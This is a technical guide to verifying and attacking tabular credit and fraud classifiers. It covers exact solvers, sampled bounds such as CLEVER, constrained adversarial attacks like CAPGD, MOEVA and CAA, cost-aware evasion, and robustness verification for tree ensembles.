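For a neural network, one valid Lipschitz constant is the product of the most that each layer can stretch a change. The product is often far too large because a single change rarely gets the maximum stretch from every layer. A small network shows how much this matters, and how better methods improve on it. Its two features are a and b, and its score is

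f = 2 − relu(a + b) − relu(a − b)

A ReLU unit, written relu, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The record is at a = b = 0, so f is 2 there. Suppose each feature can change by at most r (an L-infinity limit).

**Multiplying the stretches.** The input to each unit can change by up to 2r, and the two units together can lower the score by up to 4r, so the score stays positive for r below 0.5. This bound is too cautious because the two inputs can't both change by 2r at once, since a + b reaches 2r only when b = r and a − b only when b = −r.

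**Relaxing the network.** A relaxation replaces each unit with a simpler function that is never smaller. If a unit's input s lies between −2r and 2r, its output is at most the linear function (s + 2r)/2. For the two units, these functions add up to a + 2r because b cancels, and this sum is at most 3r. The score therefore stays positive for r below 0.67.

We can prove a lower bound on the distance by checking every case. Each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. If both are on, their outputs add up to 2a. If only one is on, the total is a + b or a − b, and if both are off, it is zero. None of these totals exceeds 2r, so the score stays positive for r below 1. Raising a by slightly more than 1 flips the decision, so the minimal distance is exactly 1.

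| Method | Lowest possible score | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stretches | 2 − 4r | 0.50 |
| Relax the network | 2 − 3r | 0.67 |
| Check every case | 2 − 2r | 1.00 |

A mixed-integer solver checks the cases systematically. It represents each unit by its input s, its output h and a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ 2r·z, h ≤ s + 2r(1 − z)

These conditions force h to equal s when z = 1 and to equal zero when z = 0. If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible h is (s + 2r)/2, which is the line used in the relaxation. A network with 72 units has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations of switches, too many to check one at a time, so the solver uses such relaxations to rule out many at once.

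This kind of solver suits tabular data because it can represent the constraints that valid inputs must satisfy. Whole-number fields become integer variables, and the one-hot columns of a categorical field become binary variables that must sum to 1. Transformers are harder to handle because they don't consist only of ReLU units and linear steps. Tree ensembles have their own exact methods.

Baluta and colleagues call a verifier *complete* if its failure to prove a decision safe guarantees that a flip exists. When an incomplete verifier fails, the result is inconclusive. The relaxation above is incomplete, because at r = 0.8 it can't prove that the decision is safe even though no flip exists within that distance.

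### What an exact solver found

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex, an exact solver, to measure how far an attack's flips were from the true minimum. Reluplex extends the simplex method of linear programming to ReLU networks instead of using mixed-integer programming. The network recognised handwritten digits and had three layers of 24 hidden units.

Each search began with an interval from zero to the distance of a flip found by the Carlini and Wagner attack. The solver then checked whether any flip existed within a chosen distance between those two ends. A proof that there was none raised the lower end, and a new flip lowered the upper end. Repeating this narrowed the interval to a chosen precision.

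In L-infinity, 38 of 90 searches finished and the rest ran out of time. For those that finished, the attack's average distance was 0.042, about 10% above the proven minimum of 0.038. In L1, only six of 90 searches finished. Where the attack did badly, gradient descent had usually started in the wrong direction, and adding random steps at the start did not help much.

A validator who averages only the finished searches leaves out records that tend to be harder to flip. The paper's averages imply that the attack's mean distance was about 0.078 for the 52 L-infinity searches that timed out, nearly twice the mean for those that finished. A record that times out should stay in the average, with the last lower bound the solver proved as its value, even if that bound is zero.

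The 2017 paper put the practical limit at a few hundred units. Later solvers can handle larger networks, and a credit model with 30 fields has far fewer inputs than the 784 pixels in this experiment. Run times still vary widely, though, so it makes sense to try ten records before promising results for a thousand.

If a person can change only two or three fields, a grid may be enough to prove a lower bound. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) scores points on a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the score can change between them. With a fine enough grid, the method proves that the minimal distance is no larger than the distance to the nearest grid point that flips the classification, and smaller by at most a margin that depends on the grid spacing. Two fields with 1,000 values each require a million scores, which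 is feasible, but thirty fields with ten values each would require 10³⁰.

### Sampled estimates are not proofs

CLEVER is a widely used score that estimates a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary but doesn't guarantee it. It samples points around the record in batches, keeps the steepest gradient from each batch, and fits a probability distribution to these maxima. From this distribution it estimates the steepest gradient in the whole region, which it uses as the Lipschitz constant. If the samples miss a steep area, the constant is too small, which makes the lower bound too large.

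Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They ran two attacks on each image and compared the smaller attack distance with the CLEVER score. Any score above that distance is wrong, because the attack changed the model's prediction within the distance that CLEVER estimated to be safe. The "robust" model in the table was trained on images with random noise and other random alterations, and the "adversarial" model was trained to resist attacks.

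| Model and norm | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Scores proven wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Robust, L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Standard, L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Robust, L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

For the robust model in L-infinity, even the average "lower bound" is above the average upper bound. The error rates in the last column are minimums, because a better attack might find flips at distances below more of the scores.

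These results used CLEVER's slowest setting, 500 batches of 1,024 samples, which took over 18 hours for the standard model in L2. With five batches of five samples, the share of wrong scores for that model rose from 15% to 37%. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise made the robust model appear smooth when sampled at random. They conclude that a reliable lower bound needs a verification method with guarantees.

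Counting flips among random points has a similar limit. Baluta and colleagues call the share of points around an input that flip its *adversarial density*, and their tool, PROVERO, can certify with high confidence that this density is below a chosen level. But a low density does not rule out a nearby flip. In the earlier linear model with 100 features, the nearest flip is 1.5 away, but fewer than one in ten million of the points at distance 3 lie across the boundary.

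### A guarantee that holds only near the boundary

Brau and colleagues derive a lower bound from a search instead of a solver. Let d be the L2 distance to the boundary, and let t be the distance to the first crossing in the direction of the gradient. They prove that, for records close enough to the boundary,

t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. If t is 0.90 and ρ is 2, for example, the boundary is between 0.45 and 0.90 away. The reason is that, near a smooth boundary, the gradient at the record points almost straight at the closest boundary point and the boundary itself is almost flat, so the crossing can't be much farther away than that point.

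The proof assumes that f is smooth, that the boundary stays within a limited region, and that the gradient is never zero on the boundary. The last assumption excludes scores that touch the threshold without crossing it. ReLU networks are not smooth because they have sharp corners, but the paper argues that a smooth function could replace them in practice.

How close is "close enough" depends on how quickly the gradient changes. With ρ at about 1.46, the theory guarantees a radius of at least 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest second derivative there. If the gradient length is never below 1 and the second derivative never exceeds 0.5, the radius is at least 0.27. A record with t below 0.27 must be within this radius, because d is never larger than t. For a linear model, the second derivative is zero, so the radius has no limit.

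These two quantities are hard to compute for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the radius from test images. Their estimate was the smallest reference distance at which t was more than ρ times that distance. With ρ at 1.46, their main method gave 0.59 for the digits, 0.58 for the traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST. All of these are less than half the average distance to the boundary, so the guarantee would not cover many images even if the radius were right.

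They then ran four attacks limited to changes of size t/ρ, the estimated radius within which every attack should fail. All four failed on the digits and the traffic signs, but on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 an attack succeeded on at least one image. The theorem remains valid, but the estimated radius was too large. A validator who can only estimate the radius should describe t/ρ as an estimate, not a proven bound.

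### How to read a bracket

Suppose a verifier proves that no permitted change smaller than 0.30 flips a decision, and an attack finds a confirmed flip of size 0.90. The minimal distance is then between 0.30 and 0.90. No permitted change within a budget of 0.25 can flip the decision, but a budget of 1.0 is enough to flip it. Nobody yet knows whether a budget of 0.5 is enough.

The true minimum may be closer to either end of the interval, so the midpoint, 0.60, is not a best estimate. In the experiment with Reluplex, the true minimum was usually close to the distance the attack found, which suggests that more verification would raise the lower end. With TabPFN, the direct attack overstated the median distance by a factor of at least two, so the upper end needed improving. The validator can find out which half of the interval contains the true minimum by running an exact solver at 0.60.

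| Result at 0.60 | New bracket |
|---|---|
| Proof that no flip exists | [0.60, 0.90] |
| Confirmed flip of size 0.55 | [0.30, 0.55] |
| No answer before the time limit | [0.30, 0.90] |

Averages work the same way, provided both ends cover the same records. Suppose a verifier proves an average lower bound of 0.40 for 150 records and times out on 50 others without proving anything. Counting those 50 as 0, the average lower bound for all 200 is 0.30. If every record has a confirmed flip and the flips average 0.90 in size, the average minimal distance lies in [0.30, 0.90]. If even one record has no confirmed flip, the upper end of the average is unknown. The median can still have a finite bracket, from the median of the lower ends to the median of the upper ends.

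Lower and upper bounds on each record's distance to the boundary also bound the share of decisions that withstand changes up to a given size. If the lower bound is above 0.5 for 40% of records and the upper bound is above 0.5 for 70%, then between 40% and 70% of the decisions withstand every change of size up to 0.5.

The lower and upper bounds can come from different tools as long as both use the same model and units. A lower bound that allows every change still holds when the applicant can change only some fields, but the flip that sets the upper bound, a change that alters the model's decision, must obey that restriction. A change is always at least as large in L2 as in L-infinity, so an L-infinity lower bound of 0.30 is also an L2 lower bound of 0.30. That bound may be loose, because a change of 0.30 in each of 30 features has an L2 length of 1.64. The validator can measure the flip directly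 in L2.

If the lower bound for a record is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. The validator should first rescore the altered record that gave the upper bound, using the production model, and recompute its distance from the original. If the predicted class does change, the distance is correct and the alteration is permitted, then the lower bound is wrong, most often because it is a linear or sampled estimate or because the verifier used a different threshold or scaling.

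## Restrict the search to changes that people can make

A search that can change every feature often returns records that nobody could submit, such as an application for a loan with a 47.3-month term. To measure how easily a person could overturn a decision, a validator has to restrict the search to feasible records, meaning those that could exist and that the person could bring about.

### The constraints in credit and fraud data

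Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy distinguish four types of constraint in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The simplest is immutability. A borrower chooses the loan amount and states an income, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records or the lender's risk grade. The second is range. For example, a payment must be above zero. The third is the kind of value a field can take. Some fields accept only whole numbers, and a one-hot category must have a single 1 with zeros elsewhere.

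The fourth type, relations between fields, causes the most trouble. A person's open accounts cannot exceed their total accounts. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate m and the number of months n:

instalment = A · m(1 + m)ⁿ / ((1 + m)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332. If the applicant asks for 9,000 instead, the instalment falls to 299. A search that lowers the amount but leaves the instalment at 332 produces a loan that cannot exist.

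In the Lending Club credit data that Simonetto and colleagues prepared, the platform controls 19 features, so they are immutable. Every feature must stay between its smallest and largest value in the training data, and ten relations must hold, seven of them non-linear.

A feasible record must be valid, meaning that it satisfies every range, type and relation constraint, and it must also be one the applicant can achieve. For example, a record with a clean credit history is valid, but an applicant who has defaulted twice cannot achieve it.

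### How constraints change the distance

In the earlier linear example, the distance rises from 1.5 to 2.5 if the applicant can change income but not debt, for instance because the lender takes the debt figure from a credit bureau. If income has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a distance of 2.5 is 50,000 euros of extra income. If the form records income in steps of 20,000, the applicant has to claim 60,000 more.

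| Permitted changes | Minimal distance |
|---|---|
| Debt and income | 1.5 |
| Income only | 2.5 |
| Income only, in whole steps | 3.0 |
| Income only, rising by at most 2 | No flip exists |

For a linear model, immutable fields drop out of the weight vector in the distance formula. Relations between fields can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model's logit has weights of −0.3 for the loan amount and 0.4 for the instalment, and an application's logit is 1.0 above the threshold. Without constraints, the L2 distance is 1.0/0.5 = 2.0, and the nearest flip raises the amount by 1.2 standard deviations and lowers the instalment by 1.6. No lender offers a bigger loan with a smaller instalment at the same rate and term. If the amount and the instalment must rise and fall together by the same number of standard deviations, moving both by one changes the logit by only 0.1. Both then have to fall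 by 10 standard deviations, and the distance is 14.1.

The ordering is general. Let S be the set of all changes that flip the decision on x, and let F be the changes in S that lead to a feasible record. Write r(x) for the smallest size in S and r_F(x) for the smallest size in F. Everything in F is also in S, so the minimum over F cannot be lower than the minimum over S. If a search returns a confirmed feasible flip δ, then δ is in F, so its size is at least r_F(x). Therefore

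r(x) ≤ r_F(x) ≤ ‖δ‖

An unconstrained attack may return a change that is in S but not in F. The size of that change is at least r(x), but it can be smaller or larger than r_F(x). When the applicant can change only income, the feasible minimum is 2.5. A good attack returns 1.5, which is too small. A poor one might stop at a flip that lowers debt by 3 and raises income by 1, and return 3.16, which is too large. Without more information, we can't tell whether the returned value is too small or too large, so it gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the feasible distance.

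Omitting a real constraint lowers the minimum distance and makes the model look easier to manipulate than it is, while adding a false one raises the minimum and hides weaknesses, which is more dangerous. If validators are unsure whether applicants can change a field, it is therefore safer to let the search change it. Validators can quickly test the list of constraints on real records. If a real application breaks a rule, either the rule is wrong or the record contains bad data.

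### Build the constraints into a gradient search

Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results works badly when a relation between features is an equation. Only a tiny fraction of possible records satisfy the instalment formula exactly, so a search that changes the amount, the rate and the instalment separately will almost never find one.

Simonetto and colleagues introduced constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), a budget-bound attack that handles the constraints during the search. It maximises the model's loss minus a penalty for each broken relation. The penalty measures how far the record is from satisfying the relation. Suppose the term must be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. A candidate with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 12 for the term and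 2 for the accounts, or 14 in total.

Each round has three steps:

1. **Move.** Take a gradient step, then project the point back into the budget.
2. **Add momentum.** Combine 75% of that move with 25% of the previous round's move, and project again.
3. **Repair.** For each equation, overwrite the field on the left with the value that the right-hand side gives. Restore immutable fields, ranges and types.

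The repair handles equations such as the instalment formula, while the penalty alone handles inequalities between fields. The step length starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls. The attack runs from both the original record and a random point nearby. A repair can push a record outside the budget, so a final check accepts a record only if it flips the prediction, satisfies every constraint and lies within the budget.

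The repair matters most on the credit data, where the relations are non-linear. TabNet, a transformer-based network, had a robust accuracy of 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it. TabTransformer, another transformer, had 27.1% with it and 38.3% without it. On the other three datasets, removing the repair made almost no difference.

### Search by evolution, and combine the two

MOEVA, an older attack by Simonetto and other colleagues, is a genetic algorithm that uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It keeps a population of about 200 altered records and creates 100 new ones per generation by recombining and mutating them. It selects survivors by how close the model is to changing its decision, how little the record was altered, and how little it violates the constraints. Because MOEVA needs no gradients, it also works on tree ensembles, for which exact searches exist too.

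The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records that CAPGD failed to flip. CAPGD takes a few seconds, so the slow search has fewer records left to work on. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets and five neural network designs with an L2 budget of 0.5. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for the risky loans in the Lending Club data:

| Network | Unaltered | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
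|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Neither of CAA's components, CAPGD and MOEVA, is reliable alone. On VIME, MOEVA left about nine times as many decisions unchanged as CAPGD did, and on TabNet, CAPGD left eight times as many unchanged as MOEVA did. Across all 20 combinations of dataset and network, CAA lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD and up to 21.7 more than MOEVA, and it ran up to five times as fast as MOEVA. Only one other attack beat it, by 0.6 points on the STG credit model.

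CAA still misses some flips. When the budget on the credit data rose from 1 to 5, measured robust accuracy rose from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack must have missed flips at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. Simonetto and colleagues warn that range limits and relations can conflict when the budget is large. A validator who wants distances can bisect over CAA's budget, taking the same precautions as with ordinary PGD.

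Running MOEVA for longer can also make it find fewer feasible flips. On TabTransformer, ten times as many generations raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 10.5%. This is probably because the algorithm trades off three criteria and can discard a feasible flip for a candidate that scores better on another criterion. A population ten times as large removed the problem but took 3.4 times as long. Saving each feasible flip as soon as it appears would guard against the loss with less computation.

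### Why ignoring constraints can make a model look robust

The same three researchers used CAA in *TabularBench*, where they also ran an attack that ignores the constraints. On the credit data, the unconstrained attack left TabTransformer's robust accuracy at 69.5%, the same as with no attack, while CAA reduced it to 7.9%. The other four networks show the same pattern. *TabularBench* concludes that ignoring domain constraints leads to overestimates of robustness.

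This result comes from how the benchmark scores attacks, and it doesn't contradict the ordering of the distances, in which dropping constraints can only bring the nearest flip closer. *TabularBench* counts an invalid record as a failed attack and reverts it to the original. The unconstrained attack may have flipped thousands of decisions, but it got credit for almost none because hardly any of the altered records were valid. If the benchmark had counted every flip, ignoring the constraints would have made the models look less robust than they are.

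Training on attacked records helped some of the credit models greatly and ruined others:

| Network | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% |

STG and TabNet did badly because, after this training, they recognised few or none of the risky loans even before an attack. A version of TabNet that also trained on synthetic records had the opposite problem, which is easier to miss. It reached 100% robust accuracy by rejecting every loan, including the 80% that borrowers repaid. The benchmark measures robust accuracy only on the class that an attacker wants to escape, so a model can improve its score by putting more people in that class. Robust accuracy therefore means little without the share of good applicants that the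 model rejects.

### Filter afterwards, or constrain the attack

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how much the treatment of constraints affects the result. It used four public datasets: Lending Club loans, online transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud competition, simulated card payments (Sparkov) and real card payments (CCFD). The three model families were a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (an ensemble of boosted decision trees), and an ensemble that averages logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network.

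For each setting, they compared three protocols. The first runs the attack without constraints. The second runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records. The third builds the constraints into the attack and has two versions. One repairs the record after every step, and the other also freezes the fields that the attacker cannot change. Perturbations were limited to an L-infinity distance of 0.1, with numerical features measured in standard deviations. The attack on the neural network was CAPGD with ten steps.

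The table shows how many valid records flipped the undefended neural network's prediction, averaged over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Filter afterwards | Repair at each step | Repair and freeze immutable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | 0.0 | – | – |

On the Lending Club data, a validator who filtered out impossible changes after the search would have been left with about four usable flips. With the same model and budget, an attack that respected the instalment formula and the limits on what borrowers can change produced 2,832. If the attack ran on the whole test set of about 26,800 loans, it flipped roughly one loan in ten.

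Freezing fields increased the number of valid flips from 2,071 to 2,832 because every flip was then valid. With repair alone, 73% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same as with frozen fields. The repair corrected mainly the instalment, so the attack could still break other relations, for example by raising open accounts above total accounts. Freezing the fields that borrowers do not control probably prevented this. It hardly reduced the total number of flips, so the model must rely heavily on fields that borrowers can change.

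The IEEE-CIS result was the opposite. The unconstrained attack flipped predictions, but every altered record was invalid, typically because it mixed categories, for example by making a card partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Restoring whole categories at each step gave 93.7 valid flips. Freezing the immutable fields reduced that number to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the model's predictive signal is in fields that a fraudster cannot edit.

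That conclusion may be too reassuring. A budget of 0.1, like the 0.3 in *Investigating Imperceptibility*, is too small to switch a category, so the repair always restores the original one. The 4.3 flips therefore come from small changes to numerical fields. They don't measure what happens when a fraudster uses a different type of card, which may be the easiest change to make.

The counts also combine flips in both directions, since the attack pushes every record towards the wrong class. Some of the 2,832 may be good loans that the attack led the model to reject, which no applicant wants. The CCFD row would be of little use even without this problem, because the data's anonymised features allow no meaningful constraints and the test set contains only about ten frauds.

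#### The changes in ranking

Zeng and colleagues also compared the three model families with the Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate transactions and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Data and model | Unconstrained attack | Filtered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
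| IEEE-CIS, neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| IEEE-CIS, XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| IEEE-CIS, ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club, neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| Lending Club, XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Lending Club, ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network drops from best of the three under the unconstrained attack to worst after filtering. On Lending Club, the ensemble replaces XGBoost in first place after filtering. XGBoost stays first on the other two datasets.

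Filtering does not give the true order, though. The neural network's filtered scores, 0.432 and 0.305, are almost the same as its scores without an attack, 0.433 and 0.308. Filtering seems to have removed nearly all of the attack's effect, so the right-hand column is probably close to a ranking by ordinary performance. The Square Attack comparison has no version with the constraints built in, but elsewhere the paper gives scores for two of the families under the protocol with repair and frozen fields. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored 0.412 and the ensemble 0.030. These scores reverse the order again, although the attacks may differ.

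#### What the counts imply for distance

*FraudBench* counts flips within a budget and does not measure minimal distances, so any conclusion about distance is an inference. If a record has a feasible flip within the budget, its nearest feasible flip is at most 0.1 standard deviations away in L-infinity. On Lending Club, building in the constraints gives this upper bound for 2,832 records, while filtering gives it for at most four. The bound is approximate because the last repair comes after the projection into the budget and can move the instalment slightly outside the budget. The experiment gives no upper bound for the remaining records. Their nearest feasible flips may lie just outside the budget or far away, or the attack may have missed flips within the budget.

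### When changes have prices and frauds differ in value

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue against using distance to measure robustness, because a fraudster does not care how similar two records are. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and gets it through has made a large, conspicuous and very profitable change. The cost of the changes limits the fraudster, and the money an attack brings in makes it worthwhile.

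They replace the norm with a cost c(x, x′), the price of turning record x into x′. In their attacks the cost is a sum of prices for the individual fields, and the price can depend on the old and the new value. They also give each fraud a gain g(x), and define the utility of an attack as

u = g(x) − c(x, x′)

A cost-bounded adversary looks for a flip that costs no more than a fixed budget. A utility-bounded adversary accepts only flips whose utility is at least some margin τ. If altering the record does not affect the gain g(x), this adversary can spend at most g(x) − τ, so the budget depends on the gain from each fraud.

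An average cost can mislead. Suppose a fraudster plans two frauds, and a lender compares two models by what it would cost the fraudster to get each fraud past them.

| Fraud | Value | Cost to evade model A | Cost to evade model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $30 | $20 | $1,500 |
| Large | $1,000 | $1,100 | $100 |
| Average | | $560 | $800 |

Model B has the higher average, but the fraudster makes $900 from the large fraud against it. Against model A, only the small fraud is worth attempting, and it earns $10. An average distance has the same weakness because it counts both frauds equally.

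Kireev and colleagues search for cheap flips by treating the feasible records as points in a network, with a link between any two that differ in one field. Numerical fields can take only values on a grid. Their Universal Greedy attack starts at the original record and repeatedly makes the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. They compared it with an exhaustive search that returns the cheapest flip on the grid. On TabNet, the greedy attack cost 3% more than the minimum on average. Across all models, the median flip was optimal, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum and a few flips cost more than 100 times the minimum. A handful of records can therefore make the average cost from a greedy search far too high.

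On IEEE-CIS, the adversary could change only three fields: the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. Close to 100% of the attacks on TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The network was different from the one in *FraudBench*, but the result shows how much an attacker can achieve by switching categories. On Home Credit, a set of home-loan applications in which 28 of the 33 fields could be changed, the average utility was between $400,000 and $600,000. Most of that must come from the value of the loans, since altering a form costs little by comparison.

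They also trained models to resist each kind of adversary. Training that assumed the same cost budget for every record gave little protection on Home Credit against adversaries who pursue profit, and in one case raised their profit. Training that set the budget by each record's gain protected against both kinds. As a baseline, they blanked out every mutable field, which left no feasible flips. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on Home Credit, where guessing achieves 50%, so a model with no feasible flips can still be nearly useless.

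The objection is right about what matters to an attacker, but a distance can still measure cost if the price of a change is proportional to its size and the same in both directions. The total cost is then an L1 norm with unit prices as weights. Finding those prices is harder. The evaluator needs one for every mutable field, as well as a value for every fraud. Kireev and colleagues argue that the prices needn't be exact as long as they are no higher than what the attacker pays, because a model that withstands an attacker at those prices also withstands one who pays more.

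This works only if the search is exact, because a greedy search can overestimate the minimum cost. Prices that are too low have the opposite effect, so the cost of a flip that a greedy search finds may be above or below the attacker's true minimum. The method also assumes that fields can change independently. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, so their experiments include nothing like the instalment formula.

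Where prices are observable, as with stolen cards or purchased accounts, a validator should report the cost of evasion and the profit alongside the distance. Misreporting income costs an applicant almost nothing directly, and the main deterrent is the risk of detection. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection, but few lenders could estimate that loss with confidence. For self-reported income, the best available measure may be a distance over the mutable fields, with higher weights for those the lender verifies.

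### When one transaction changes many features

Fraud models rarely score a raw transaction alone. The system first computes more features from the customer's history, such as the number of recent payments and their mean. An attacker who changes the transaction also changes these features, though *TabularBench* points out that the attacker may not even know they exist.

Suppose nine payments with a mean of 50 have been made with a card, and a fraudster wants to spend 900. The model uses the number of payments, their mean including the current one, and the ratio of the current payment to that mean.

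| Fraudster's action | Payments | Mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of 900 | 10 | 135 | 6.7 |
| One payment of 300 | 10 | 75 | 4.0 |
| Third of three payments of 300 | 12 | 112.5 | 2.7 |

A search that works directly on the model's features might lower the ratio to 2.7 while leaving the amount at 900 and the mean at 135. No sequence of payments can produce that record, so the reported distance may be too small. Marking the computed features as immutable may instead make the distance too large. The fraudster can't edit the ratio directly but can lower it by splitting the payment, and a search that freezes the ratio will miss this flip. If some of the fields that *FraudBench* froze on IEEE-CIS are aggregates of this kind, its count of 4.3 is too low for this reason too.

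The remedy is to search over the fraudster's actions. Let z be the raw transactions and φ the code that computes the features, so that the model's input is φ(z). The search changes z, reruns φ and scores the result. Every relation among the computed features then holds automatically, and the validator only has to list constraints for the raw fields. The size of the change can be measured on the raw fields or on the features, and the report should state which, because altering a single amount changes several features.

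The code for φ often counts, groups and looks up values, so it has no useful gradient, and the search usually has to be evolutionary or greedy. The search may also need to change several transactions at once. It can add payments to a card's record but not delete them, because a fraudster could not delete them.

If φ cannot be rerun, the validator has to write its effects as relations between features, which makes the search much harder. For example, the botnet data in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* have 756 features that summarise packets, bytes and connection times for each network port. These features are linked by 360 constraints, two of which involve 90 features each. CAPGD found no valid flip on any of the five networks. MOEVA left the RLN network at 94.0% robust accuracy after 100 generations, which made the model look secure, but the figure fell to 24.1% with 200 generations and to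 zero with 1,000.

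## Measure the distance for tree ensembles

Many credit and fraud models are random forests or boosted trees, such as XGBoost. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 40,000, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed value. A random forest averages the values of its trees or counts their votes, and a boosted ensemble adds the values.

The score changes only when a feature crosses a split point, which is the number in one of these questions, so it is constant inside a box of feature values and jumps at the edges. The gradient is zero inside every box and does not exist at the split points, so PGD stays where it starts and DeepFool divides by zero. The software may then return the original record, which doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Recording this as a distance of zero makes the model look fragile, and counting it as a survived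 attack makes the model look robust.

Estimating the slope from two nearby scores does not help much. If the two points are 0.002 apart and no split lies between them, the estimate is zero. If a split between them changes the logit by 0.05, the estimate is 25, though the score may then stay constant over a much longer distance.

### The exact distance for one tree

Finding the minimal distance for a single tree requires no search. Suppose a tree uses two features scaled from 0 to 1 and rejects an application at (0.4, 0.7). One accepting leaf covers the box from 0.5 to 1 in the first feature and from 0 to 0.6 in the second. Reaching it requires raising the first feature by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1. The only other accepting leaf covers 0 to 0.5 in the first feature and 0 to 0.55 in the second, so reaching it requires lowering only the second feature, by 0.15.

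| Accepting leaf | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] by [0, 0.6] | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| [0, 0.5] by [0, 0.55] | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Minimal distance | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For an input to reach a leaf, a feature already inside the leaf's interval generally does not move, and any other feature moves to the nearest edge of its interval. The minimal distance is the smallest distance to any leaf with the other decision, and which leaf is nearest depends on the norm. Changing the decision may require moving a feature slightly past the edge, depending on which side of the split receives values exactly equal to the threshold.

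Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that the time this takes grows linearly with the size of the tree. Many restrictions on the permitted changes are easy to add. For example, the validator skips any leaf that requires changing an immutable field, and moves a whole-number field to the nearest whole number inside the box.

### Why many trees are harder than one

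In an ensemble, a changed record lands in one leaf of every tree, so those leaves must all overlap. The following example extends one from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023). Three trees vote on an application using a single feature, whose value is 11.

| Value of the feature | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
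| Above 10, up to 12 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Above 12, up to 17 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Above 17 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A change of about 1 can flip either tree 1 or tree 2. Two rejections would be a majority, but these two trees can't both reject, because one requires a value below 10 and the other a value above 12. The minimal distance for the ensemble is 6, so combining the distances of the separate trees would give a figure that is far too small.

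A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations of one leaf per tree. In most combinations, the leaves' regions don't all overlap, so no input can reach every leaf. Finding a combination that an input can reach and that flips the decision is hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether any such combination exists, even without finding the nearest one, is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

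The proof turns each clause into a tree. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and a tree returns 1 if its clause holds and −m if it fails, where m is the number of clauses. The outputs add up to m if every clause holds and to at most −1 if any fails. A method that could always tell quickly whether some input gives the ensemble a positive score could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that.

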